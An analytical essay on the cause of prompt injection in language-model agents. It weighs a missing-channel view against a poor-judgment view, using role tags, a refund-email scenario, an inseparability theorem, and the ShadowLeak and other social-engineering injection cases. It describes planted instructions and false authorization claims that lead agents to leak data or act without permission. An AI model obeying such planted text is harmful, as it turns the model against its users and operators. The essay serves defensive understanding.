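# Whether prompt injection stems from missing channels or from poor judgment about whom to obey

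## What a prompt injection is and how a language model receives text

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker writes text that the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file, and the text makes the model act against what its user, or the company running the application, asked it to do. The attacker has no authority over the model and needs no access to the computer it runs on. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) notes that OWASP, a foundation that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its 2025 list for applications built on large language models.

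The harm a prompt injection can cause depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only produces text can at worst produce nonsense or reveal information it has access to. An agent, a model connected to tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a payment system, can also send messages, make purchases and delete data.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives documents and conversations as sequences of numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, describes tokens as atomic units such as a word or a piece of a word. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, the software adds that token to the end of the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. A reply of a few hundred words takes several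 hundred such rounds.

Apart from what training has fixed in its parameters, the model has only that one sequence to work from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes some odd consequences. If an exchange is deleted from the sequence, then for the model it never took place, and if one of the model's earlier replies is rewritten, the new version becomes its memory of what it said. A person can tell her own thoughts from someone else's speech because she doesn't hear her thoughts through her ears, but a model receives its earlier reasoning as text in the same sequence as everyone else's.

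OpenAI has published a worked example in its formatting guide for gpt-oss, a family of models that developers can run themselves. The user wants to know the weather in San Francisco. By the time the model is ready to answer, its input contains, in this order:

- system text giving the model's identity, the date and how much reasoning to do;
- the developer's instructions, with a list of the functions the model may call;
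- the user's question;
- the model's own note that it needs the weather function;
- its call to that function, with the name of the city;
- the function's reply, which is that the day is sunny and the temperature 20;
- a marker that opens the model's next message.

All of this is one string. It includes the model's private note because the model called a tool partway through its reasoning and needs the note to continue. Once the model has given a final answer, the software should normally drop the reasoning from later inputs.

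A weather service returns a couple of values, but a browser or mailbox tool puts text written by strangers in the same place in the sequence, often a great deal of it. Ye and colleagues show what an agent receives after it opens a shopping page. In their example, the planted command is a few tokens in a very long stretch of product text.

### Role tags and who writes them

Role tags give the sequence some structure. These special markers label each stretch of text as system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool text. They began as a formatting trick. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so people who wanted an answer typed "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, and the model filled in what would plausibly follow. According to Ye and colleagues, software began adding the labels with ChatGPT in 2022, and users could no longer change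 them. Tags for tool results and private reasoning came later, each to solve an immediate engineering problem.

According to the *Model Spec*, the application, not the model, always sets the role of a message from outside. The model does produce some tags, such as those in gpt-oss that separate its reasoning from its final answer, but it does not label the user's words or the contents of an email, and neither can the email's sender. A genuine tag is a single reserved token, such as number 200006 in gpt-oss's vocabulary, which opens a message. If somebody types the same characters into a chat window, the provider's software can break them up into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives text that resembles a tag but isn't one. People who run a model on their own machines can insert real tags, but they already control the whole application.

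Developers train models to give different weight to text under different tags, a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. The guide for gpt-oss puts system text at the top, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool text. The October 2025 *Model Spec* is stricter about the lowest level. It gives tool messages and quoted text no authority, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless someone higher in the ranking has delegated authority to that text. OpenAI has since revised the document, including in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

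Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, starts from parties instead of message types. It uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. Documents, search results and tool output are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat instructions inside them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, but should take their presence into account when deciding what its principals would want.

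A role tag is much less specific than a principal. It records how text arrived but not who wrote it. OpenAI defines even the user tag as partly a catch-all for data that a developer wants to provide. When a mail program returns twenty messages, a single tool tag covers those from the user's manager, a newsletter and a fraudster.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The earliest cases were direct, meaning that the attacker typed into the application. Simon Willison, the programmer who named the attack, describes an example in *Prompt injection* (2023). A developer writes a prompt telling the model to translate the following text into French, and the application adds whatever the user enters. The user enters a request to do something else, and the model follows it instead of the developer's instruction. The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) urges developers to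 put such untrusted text in a clearly delimited data format, because it can otherwise be "extremely difficult" for a model to distinguish it from the developer's own instructions.

In an indirect injection, the attacker never interacts with the application but places text in something the model will retrieve, such as a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) set out this form of the attack and demonstrated it on test applications and real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The victim is now the user, who asked for something harmless and may never see the text that diverted the model. Most of the present dispute is about indirect injection, because agents read so much text written by other people.

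A jailbreak is different from a prompt injection, though Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term for the other. In a jailbreak, the user seeks forbidden output, such as a recipe for a drug, and tries to get around the model's safety training. The source of the request is not in question, and a successful attempt gives the user what they asked for. The two share some techniques. For example, Ye and colleagues describe text that imitates the model's private reasoning, which an attacker can place in either a user's message or a tool's output.

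### The refund email

Suppose an office worker has an assistant with access to her mailbox and her employer's expenses system. She asks it to summarise the morning's email. In one message, the sender requests a travel refund for a colleague and adds that the department head has approved it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use this example to argue that the danger depends on whether the right person really gave the approval, not on whether the message contains an instruction.

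The assistant faces three separate questions about this message. The first is authorship, or who wrote the text. The message carries a colleague's name, but an impostor could have put it there, and the tool tag shows only that the message came from the mailbox. The second is authority, or whether that party may ask for this, which depends on the delegation, meaning what the user has authorised the assistant to do and within what limits. The third is truth, or whether the department head approved the refund.

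The questions come apart as soon as the circumstances vary, even though the email stays the same to the letter.

| Circumstances | Who wrote it | May they ask for this? | Is the approval real? | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked only for a summary | The colleague | No | Yes | Mention the request and file nothing |
| The user asked it to process approved refunds | The colleague | Yes | Yes | File the refund |
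| The user asked it to process approved refunds | The colleague | Yes, if approved | No | Check with the department head, file nothing |
| The user asked it to process approved refunds | An outsider using the colleague's name | No | No | File nothing and warn the user |

Knowing for certain who wrote a piece of text would expose the outsider, but it wouldn't show whether a colleague's approval was genuine or made up. In the summary-only case, the author is known and the text is true, yet filing the refund would still be wrong because the user never asked for it.

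A narrow request settles in advance most questions about what the assistant is authorized to do. If the user asks only for a summary of her emails, the assistant has no reason to make a payment. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a page of advice for the public, warns against telling an agent to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because such a broad instruction makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. Almost any plausible request in an email would fall within that instruction, so the assistant could judge the request only by who wrote it and whether its claims are true.

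### Two diagnoses

According to the channel view, prompt injection happens because instructions and data have no separate channels into the model. A channel is a route whose contents the system treats as all one kind, such as instructions or data, regardless of their wording. The proposed remedy is to build separate channels, so that text written by an outsider can never arrive as a command.

According to the judgment view, prompt injection happens because the model judges poorly whom to obey, on which matters, and on what evidence. The argument is that people also take in commands and content together, and they resist manipulation by judging who may ask what of them. The proposed remedy is better judgment, backed by the kinds of limits that human employees work under, such as a spending cap or a second signature.

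The two views differ on which question is most basic. On the channel view, it is authorship. A system that can identify with certainty which words came from an outsider can avoid treating them as orders, without weighing how persuasive they are. On the judgment view, authority and truth come first, and authorship is one piece of evidence about them. The views therefore imply that different defenses will work. If the channel view is right, reliably marking the origin of text should defeat planted commands, including new ones. If the judgment view is right, many attacks should still succeed even when every line is correctly labeled with its author, and the gains should come from teaching the model what its user has delegated and when to check a claim.

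Common definitions of prompt injection tend to favor one of the two views. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed by a user runs as part of a database command. Under his definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. This comes close to assuming the channel view. OpenAI's advice page favors the judgment view by calling prompt injection a type of social engineering and comparing it to phishing, in which a fraudster tricks a person into handing over information. We can leave the cause open by defining the attack by its result, as text from a party without authority that makes a model act against what its user or operator asked.

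The choice of definition affects how real cases are classified. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which the agent ran a hostile file it had downloaded. Willison filed the report among his *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* but then conceded to a reader that it was not the classic form, because the model never followed a planted instruction. He called it a "confused environment" attack. The made-up approval in the refund email is hard to classify for the same reason. When the user has told the assistant to process approved refunds, hers is the only instruction it needs to follow, and the dishonest colleague just adds a false statement of fact.

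Ordinary role tags complicate the disagreement further because they are already a kind of channel. Software writes them, outsiders cannot forge the real tokens, and developers train models to treat anything inside a tool tag as data. Defenders of the judgment view can point out that injections still get through this channel. Defenders of the missing-channel view can reply that a tag is only another token in the same stream, which the model has to learn to respect, and Ye and colleagues report that models often go by how a passage sounds instead. On this view, a tag would be a full channel only if the wording of the text inside it could not override it.

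## The case that the cause is a missing channel

Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which outsiders slip their own commands into a program's messages to a database. SQL is the language of those messages, and programmers have long known how to prevent the attack. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped that the solution for language models might look similar.

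Suppose a website looks up its customers by name. The careless way to do this is to paste whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks in a ready-made command:

`select * from users where username = '...'`

A visitor called O'Brien breaks it. The apostrophe in his name closes the quotation, and the database tries to run "Brien" as part of the command. He only gets an error message, but a visitor who knows SQL can close the quotation on purpose and go on to order the deletion of the whole table. A parameterised query has a placeholder instead:

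`select * from users where username = ?`

The program now sends the name separately from the command, and the database looks for a user with exactly that name. If a visitor types a valid command, the database only compares that text with the names it holds. Nobody has to recognise hostile input or predict new attacks, so the method prevents SQL injection wherever programmers use it.

Willison wanted GPT-3 to work the same way, with one parameter for the instructions and others for blocks of data that the model would interpret differently. He admitted he had no idea how feasible this was. Niel Thiart pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already took an instruction and an input as separate parameters, but planted commands in the input still worked, presumably because the model received both as one sequence. In April 2023 Willison added that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult,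 if not impossible, on the current architecture.

Four days after the first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison explained that a filter stopping 99 percent of attacks would not satisfy him, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Willison also quoted a fellow programmer who objected to the comparison with SQL injection, because defenses against SQL injection correct mistakes of syntax, and English has no formal syntax that separates orders from other text.

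### Whistling into the telephone

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, describes another precedent in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a 2024 essay on his site Schneier on Security. He compares language models with the American telephone network of the 1960s. AT&T's switches took commands as tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. Anyone who played a tone of 2,600 hertz into a pay phone could call for free, and a plastic whistle from a cereal box made that tone. AT&T changed some tones, made others more complicated and tried to keep them secret, but people kept finding new tricks. The problem went away only in the 1980s, when a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel, so tones played on the voice line no longer controlled the switches.

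Schneier compares today's defenses against prompt injection to AT&T's altered tones. He argues that developers can block known attacks, but not the whole class as long as data and commands share a channel.

He then concedes that the comparison doesn't extend to the remedy. A telephone switch can connect a call regardless of what the callers say, but a language model can't summarize or answer a letter unless the letter affects what the model does. Schneier calls this influence of data on behavior a feature, and says it also makes prompt injection possible. Willison reposted this passage on his weblog (2024).

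The channel view therefore needs a narrower idea of separation than the telephone network offers. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for marking data inside the model, provides one in which instructions determine which function the model carries out and data is only the input to that function. If the user asks for a French translation of an email, the email's words determine which French words come out, but not whether the model translates.

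This works well for translation but less well for the refund email. Once the user has told her assistant to process approved refunds, the email has to affect whether the assistant pays and how much. An outsider's text then legitimately influences an action, and separating it from the instructions doesn't determine how much influence it should have.

Schneier's position had hardened by October 2025. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), he and Barath Raghavan write that prompt injection might be unsolvable in today's language models because they have no mechanism for marking what each token is allowed to do. Attackers can copy delimiters and claim a higher place in the instruction hierarchy, they argue, and a second model added as a check can itself be attacked. The point about delimiters is overstated, since a copied role tag is not a real one. Whether a model acts on a false claim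 of priority depends on what it has learned, and only experiments can settle that.

Ariel Fogel of OWASP also called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### An inherently confusable deputy

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against the analogy that gave the attack its name. Its author, who signs as David C and is the agency's technical director for platforms research, accepts that the cause is a missing channel. Developers join their own instructions to untrusted text and then treat the model's answer as if a firm boundary separated the two. For example, a recruiter's software might ask a model to score CVs, and a candidate can hide a line in his CV that tells the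 model to approve him.

David C argues that the SQL remedy isn't available for language models. A parameterised query works because a database engine already distinguishes commands, which it executes, from values, which it stores or compares. A programmer who pastes the two together blurs that distinction, and the placeholder restores it. A language model has no such distinction to restore, because it puts instructions and documents through the same calculation, which only predicts the next token. Developers can try to detect attacks, train the model to favor real instructions or highlight which text is data, but in his view these methods all impose the idea of an instruction on a technology that doesn't inherently contain it. He concludes that the flaw may never be fully mitigated.

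He also worries that the analogy could mislead developers. SQL injection is almost thirty years old, and by his account attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases but before most had adopted the fix. Developers who expect a similar fix for prompt injection may build language models into everything and wait for a fix that never comes.

The argument from "next token" shows only that the architecture doesn't guarantee a separation between instructions and data. A model could still learn one. Nothing in the architecture separates French from English either, yet models learn to keep the two apart very well. David C's practical advice fits this weaker conclusion. He recommends marking external text as data because it makes attacks harder, and tells readers to beware of any product that claims to stop them.

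He proposes comparing prompt injection to a confused deputy instead of to SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority induces to use its own authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. University of Texas lecture slides on the paper describe how the problem arose. The compiler had permission to update a billing file that recorded how much computing each customer used. Customers did not have that permission, but they could name the file where the compiler would write debugging notes. If a customer named the billing file, the operating system would check that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

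In this story, the file name arrived in the slot meant for a file name, as it would in a parameterised query, so no data turned into a command. The mistake was about authority, because the compiler used its billing permission on behalf of a customer who had no such permission. Hardy took the episode as proof that systems need capabilities, which tie a file's name to the permission to use it, so that a customer can pass on only the access he has himself.

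The confused deputy fits awkwardly with the channel diagnosis, because it concerns whose authority lies behind a request, which is the question the judgment view puts first. David C connects the two by arguing that language models are "inherently" confusable. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, he says, but no repair makes a language model impossible to confuse. Developers should therefore assume that someone will mislead the model, and use ordinary software to limit what it can then do. He quotes with approval a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have no access to the expenses system. Where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

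### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to state the channel diagnosis mathematically. Their model receives trusted instructions *s* followed by untrusted content *u*, as one sequence. It converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same whether the token appears in *s* or *u*. The model computes its output from the whole sequence, including what the preprint calls control-authoritative actions: whether to refuse, whether to use a tool, which policy to apply and what to write to memory.

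They then define a security property, Semantic-Faithful Control. Take any two untrusted texts *u* and *u′* that mean the same thing for the task at hand. The property holds if the model's control decisions are equally probable in both cases:

control decisions given (*s*, *u*) = control decisions given (*s*, *u′*)

A refund request should lead to the same decision about the expenses system whether it is written in plain English or in an unusual character encoding, because the model is allowed to respond to what a text means but not to its format.

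The proof begins with a guessing game. Somebody sees one of the model's internal representations and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when each is equally likely. The best strategy is always to name the source that produces this representation more often. Even then, the guesser will be wrong with probability

P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. It is half the sum, over all possible representations, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two sources give each one. TV is 0 if both sources produce the same representations equally often, in which case the guesser does no better than a coin toss, and 1 if no representation ever comes from both, in which case the guesser makes no mistakes. A TV of 0.98 gives an error rate of ½ × (1 − 0.98), or 1 percent.

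Instructions and emails obviously overlap in single tokens, since both contain words like "the" and "write". Pant and colleagues compared four public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that between 62 and 82 percent of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the tokenizer. From their frequency counts, we can calculate that the two sources share between 52 and 55 percent of their probability (1 − TV), so someone guessing the source of a single token without its context would be wrong about 26 or 27 percent of the time.

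The proof then shows that untrusted text reaches the control decisions. A language model computes each new state partly as a weighted sum over earlier positions, a mechanism called attention. Untrusted positions contribute to the result if they have any weight, and a model that gave them none couldn't answer a question about a document.

The remaining step in the argument is that training can't close the gap. One request can be encoded in endless ways, through paraphrase, translation, odd characters or meaningless additions. Developers can train on only a finite number of these, and correct behavior on those doesn't guarantee correct behavior on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control.

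Pant and colleagues exempt several designs from their theorem. It doesn't cover a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or one whose attention structurally blocks untrusted text from the computations behind control decisions. A model with a source label that no user can write and no layer can erase is also exempt, and they cite ASIDE as an early example. So is a system in which an outside program makes the decisions about tools and memory. The theorem is therefore about what a model can guarantee alone, and a product built around the same model may be able to guarantee more.

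### What the proof leaves open

A language model's decisions, such as whether to pay a refund, depend on contextual states, the numbers it computes at each position from everything up to that point. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in these states. They argue that perfectly separate representations would leave the model unable to process user input in the same space as instructions. But one state can hold information about both a text's meaning and its source, so marking the source need not stop the model from processing the text.

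A mathematical result from the previous autumn makes the assumption harder to defend. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard model with random starting parameters and ordinary training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same state at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. If software puts a role tag that outsiders can't forge before each stretch of text, the sequence leading up to a word in an email always differs from any sequence leading up to a word in the system text. The resulting states differ too, so TV is 1 and the least possible error is zero.

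That doesn't mean the model uses the difference, which may be tiny. Quantization, the common practice of rounding a model's numbers to save memory, can also produce collisions. But the formula describes an ideal guesser that would miss nothing, and for that guesser the overlap needs a proof. There is also some evidence that the difference is not so tiny. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of ordinary models and found that, after several layers, the classifiers could reliably separate instruction tokens from data tokens.

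Pant and colleagues ran 300 system prompts and 300 user messages through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and compared the average states at five layers. The distance between the two groups rose from 0.61 at the first of the five to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31, which they interpret as substantial overlap throughout. But they measured maximum mean discrepancy, whereas the theorem uses total variation distance. Maximum mean discrepancy depends on how close the points are to each other, so two groups that share no points can still score low. System prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style, so the comparison can't separate the effect of source from that of content. A cleaner test would put the same text under different tags.

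Even if we grant the overlap, the last step of the proof goes too far. Pant and colleagues infer that the property *fails* on some new encoding because training can't *guarantee* the right decision there. Testing a calculator on a thousand sums doesn't guarantee that it will get the next one right, but it doesn't show that it will get it wrong either. In their discussion, they say more carefully that the result rules out perfect prevention but leaves room for useful defenses. The theorem is compatible with a model that errs once in a billion attacks and with one that errs every second time. In their own behavioral test, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, refused the harmful requests under all five attack techniques. The attacks changed the length and phrasing of the replies, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly violate their property.

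A more serious difficulty is that Semantic-Faithful Control requires decisions to depend only on a request's meaning, and says nothing about its source. An assistant that files every refund requested by email, whatever the language or encoding, has this property perfectly, yet any fraudster can use it to steal from its owner. The property also isn't clearly necessary for security. If an assistant ignores a planted request in plain English but refuses to touch the mailbox when the same request arrives encoded, it has treated the two differently without obeying either. The proof doesn't show why the lack of a guarantee of this property would mean that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented.

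Pant and colleagues describe their theorem as the first impossibility result specific to prompt injection, to their knowledge, but a narrower one had appeared two months earlier in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026). It concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. If similar prompts get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass through unchanged, the wrapper can't make every output safe. It has to leave at least one prompt on the border between safe and unsafe unchanged, and under some further conditions a region of unsafe prompts beyond that border also gets through. The result doesn't apply to a wrapper that blocks some prompts but not similar ones, or that changes some safe ones.

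The inseparability theorem would also seem to apply to a human brain. A clerk in the expenses office hears her manager and a stranger through the same ears and understands both with the same knowledge of English. Voices and letterheads can be faked. The same brain takes in the stranger's story and decides whether to pay him, and it has learned from a finite number of cases. By the theorem's reasoning, nobody can guarantee that she will treat every rewording of a request alike. This is surely true, but employers still trust clerks with refunds. Schneier and Raghavan wrote that we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations, and a reader commented under their essay that this would rule out any system built on humans, although we rely quite well on shops and hospitals.

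So the theorem can't explain why a model would be easier to fool than a clerk. Defenders of the channel view can answer that offices don't depend on the clerk alone. A required second signature is an outside check on her decision, and the theorem doesn't apply to systems with outside checks.

### What the view predicts

The channel view makes predictions that experiments can test, so it doesn't depend on the theorem. Its most distinctive prediction is that robustness should depend on separating text by source, not on general ability. If developers mark the source of text inside a model and change nothing else, attacks should succeed less often, even if nobody has taught the model about attacks. Zverev and colleagues designed ASIDE around this expectation and deliberately left safety training out of their experiments. A more capable model that still receives all text as one stream should gain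 little robustness. Schneier and Raghavan argue that the ability to follow instructions in ordinary language is inseparable from the vulnerability, so there is no reason to expect a model to become safer as it gets better at following instructions.

The view also predicts that training alone will keep failing against adaptive attacks. A trained model may do very well on a fixed list of known attacks, but attackers who study the defense should still get through. This prediction rests on the record of earlier defenses and the analogy with AT&T's tones, not on the theorem, which sets no minimum failure rate. If a model protected only by its training withstood long and skilled adaptive attack, that would count strongly against the prediction.

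With enforced separation, on the other hand, even a gullible model should be safe from planted commands. If ordinary software decides whether the assistant may use the expenses system, an email that completely persuades the model still won't move any money. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, relies on this principle and controls the agent from outside the model.

The history of buffer overflows suggests where this prediction may fail. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, and the computer runs the excess as code. Pant and colleagues treat this as the closest parallel to prompt injection. In 2003 AMD introduced a hardware marker that stops a processor from running data as code, which is the kind of separation that advocates of the channel view want. Attackers got around it by supplying only data and using that data to make the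 program's own code run in an order that suited them. It took about three decades of layered defenses, and eventually safer programming languages, to bring the problem under control.

Prompt injection could develop in the same way. Once planted commands stop working, attackers can plant false information instead, such as the made-up approval in the refund email. A parameterised query doesn't protect against this either, since it will store a false address as well as a true one. If most successful attacks needed only a convincing lie, the missing channel would explain just a small part of the problem.

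## The case that the cause is poor judgment about whom to obey

Bruce Schneier, who compared language models with the old telephone network on Schneier on Security, also co-wrote a statement of the opposing view. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) imagine a drive-through customer who orders a double cheeseburger and large fries, then tells the worker to ignore her previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker serves the food but doesn't hand over the money.

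The customer made both requests in one sentence. A label marking the words as a customer's wouldn't have helped her, because the burger order came from the same customer. She can tell the requests apart because she knows what customers may ask for. On the judgment view, a model that hands over the money either lacks this knowledge or fails to use it.

Supporters of this view differ in how much they claim. The mildest claim is that today's models are more gullible than people and could become less so. Some add that separating instructions from data would solve little, because attackers now rely on lies, or would do harm, because a useful assistant has to act on what it reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian want to replace the idea of instructions hidden in data with a theory of when an action fits its context.

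### What the drive-through worker knows

Schneier and Raghavan say people have three layers of defense. Instinct gives them a rough sense of what is normal and makes them careful about large or irreversible losses. Social life teaches them whom to trust, because they remember who helped them and who cheated them. Institutions add training, approvals and a manager to call, which let a worker deal with strangers all day.

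These defenses help people weigh what they see and hear, who is asking, and what is appropriate in their role. The role may matter most, as when a worker sticks to the rules in front of an angry customer, or the person asking may matter most, as when an employee carries out a superior's order that she believes is against the rules. People also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and think again when something feels wrong.

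Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models reduce all this to similarity between texts. If you describe the drive-through to a chatbot and ask whether the worker should give a customer the money, it will answer no. But it doesn't distinguish taking real orders at a restaurant from discussing a hypothetical case. An unsure worker can ask her boss, whereas a model usually makes the decision itself, because its developers trained it to give answers and to please. They also trained it for average cases, while security depends on rare, extreme ones.

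The essay mentions a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. This is a better example for the judgment view than the cash drawer. The customer used the ordering system to place an order, so nothing crossed from one channel to another. A human worker would have recognized that the order was absurd.

The essay offers no experiments, however, and its claim about text similarity is hard to reconcile with its own example. A chatbot that answers correctly about the hypothetical worker has the relevant knowledge, so its failure would be in not applying it when doing the job itself. The comparison is also a little generous to people, because the restaurant's approvals and managers are outside checks that account for some of the worker's good record. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that people get fooled too, and describe a scammer of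 the 1990s and 2000s who phoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees.

They attribute overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices, and the missing interruption reflex to an engineering deficiency, but they say that resisting prompt injection requires fundamental advances in AI science. They also say they don't know whether anyone can build a model that receives trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel and is immune to prompt injection, which is compatible with the view that missing channels are the cause.

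Their practical advice doesn't depend on good judgment either. They suspect that an AI agent can have only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security. A drive-through needs speed and security, so they would train its agent narrowly on the language of food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager. The agent would only have to recognize that a request for the cash drawer isn't a food order, without understanding why the request is wrong.

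### From planted commands to con tricks

The comparison with fraud against people is older than the essay. Kellogg (2024), in *Application Phishing*, rejected the analogy with SQL injection because an attacker persuades the model in language that looks just like valid input. He credited Nathan Hamiel, whose post from the previous October was titled "Prompt Injection is Social Engineering Applied to Applications". Social engineering is the security term for manipulating people into giving away access or information.

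OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Early attackers could add an instruction to a Wikipedia article, and a model that had not been trained on hostile text would often follow it. As models became smarter, these plain commands worked less well, and attackers began adding social engineering.

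OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and lists routine tasks. It also claims that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to process employee profiles, and tells the assistant to send an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In OpenAI's test, the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on her new employee process, and the attack worked 50 percent of the time.

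This appears to be ShadowLeak. The security firm Radware reported a 100 percent success rate for the attack after a long period of trial and error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* reports that its discoverers also described it as full of social engineering. Each success rate is for one carefully polished email, so we can't infer from either how often such attacks work in general.

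The email only partly supports the judgment view. Its claim of authorization is false, and a model could have noticed that the user had asked for research and never mentioned sending an address to anyone. But the email also gives the assistant orders, and a model that took no orders from emails would have been safe without examining the claim. The dishonest colleague in the refund example supports the view better, because he gives no order that the user hasn't already authorized. OpenAI doesn't publish counts of the different kinds of attack, so the only evidence we have for the trend is the company's own statement.

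OpenAI's argument about filters doesn't depend on the trend. Many companies place a filter, a second program that separates hostile text from ordinary text, between the agent and the outside world. OpenAI argues that recognizing a well-written attack is as hard as detecting a lie, and that the filter often lacks the necessary context. The restructuring email mentions a meeting last Thursday, and a filter that receives only the email can't determine whether that meeting took place. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that two such filters did little better than chance on emails whose only fault was a false claim of authorization.

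OpenAI proposes treating an agent like a customer-service employee who can issue refunds and gift cards. The company has to trust her to give them for good reasons, but some customers threaten her or falsely claim that a refund never arrived. The company expects some of them to succeed, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious emails. Shadwell and Spânu advise developers to ask what controls a human agent would have in the same situation and build those. They also expect, without giving evidence, that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human agent, but say using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

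If prompt injection were social engineering, models that resist social engineering should also resist prompt injection. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares agents facing scams with and without added prompt injections. Without injections, GPT-6 was the least vulnerable base model, scoring 16.9 percent on the study's measure, but its score rose to 42.5 percent with them. GPT-5.4's score rose from 18.1 to 68.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 35.0 to 15.6 percent, apparently because noticing an injection made it more cautious.

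The study concludes that the two kinds of resistance are "orthogonal", or independent, but a few models that diverge can't establish that. Still, the result for GPT-6 is awkward for OpenAI's comparison, because a model that resisted con artists well became much easier to exploit when the con included planted commands. The result for Opus fits the judgment view better, since a person who notices a misspelled web address in a letter from her bank will doubt the rest of the letter too. For most models, the injections reduced the money lost, because they cut short the gradual escalation the scam relied on.

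### The clerk and the cry for help

Some opponents of the channel view argue that we shouldn't want complete separation even if engineers could provide it. In a thought experiment from programmers' online debates, a clerk types figures from printed pages into a computer. Her employer has told her to copy what is there without acting on it. Between two rows of numbers, she finds a message from people who say they are locked in the basement and need her to call the police.

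The clerk knows that this message doesn't come from her employer. If it is believable enough, we want her to do something about it anyway, and we would want the same of an AI system. So text from a stranger has to change what the reader does once it is credible enough, and an attacker can try to make it that credible. The clerk could be cautious and tell her manager first, but that is a bad idea if the message names the manager as the kidnapper.

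Defenders of the channel view can reasonably answer that the clerk isn't obeying the message, since its writers have no authority over her. She treats it as evidence that people are in danger and acts out of her own concern for them. On this view, a model could treat outside text as information and never as a command, which is the rule for Claude in Anthropic's constitution.

Accepting this answer means giving up the stricter separation in the ASIDE proposal, where instructions alone determine which function the model carries out. The clerk was instructed to copy, but she called the police because of something in the data. The weaker rule still holds, but it can't stop an attacker who invents an emergency.

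A clerk hired to copy messages should copy a cry for help even if she doubts it. If she leaves it out, she has failed at her job, and nobody who reads her copy will know. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) observes that a model can avoid carrying out a planted instruction either by processing it as data or by leaving it out. Existing benchmarks count both as successful defenses. The paper's benchmark, SecFid, uses tasks in which executing the text, processing it and ignoring it produce three different outputs.

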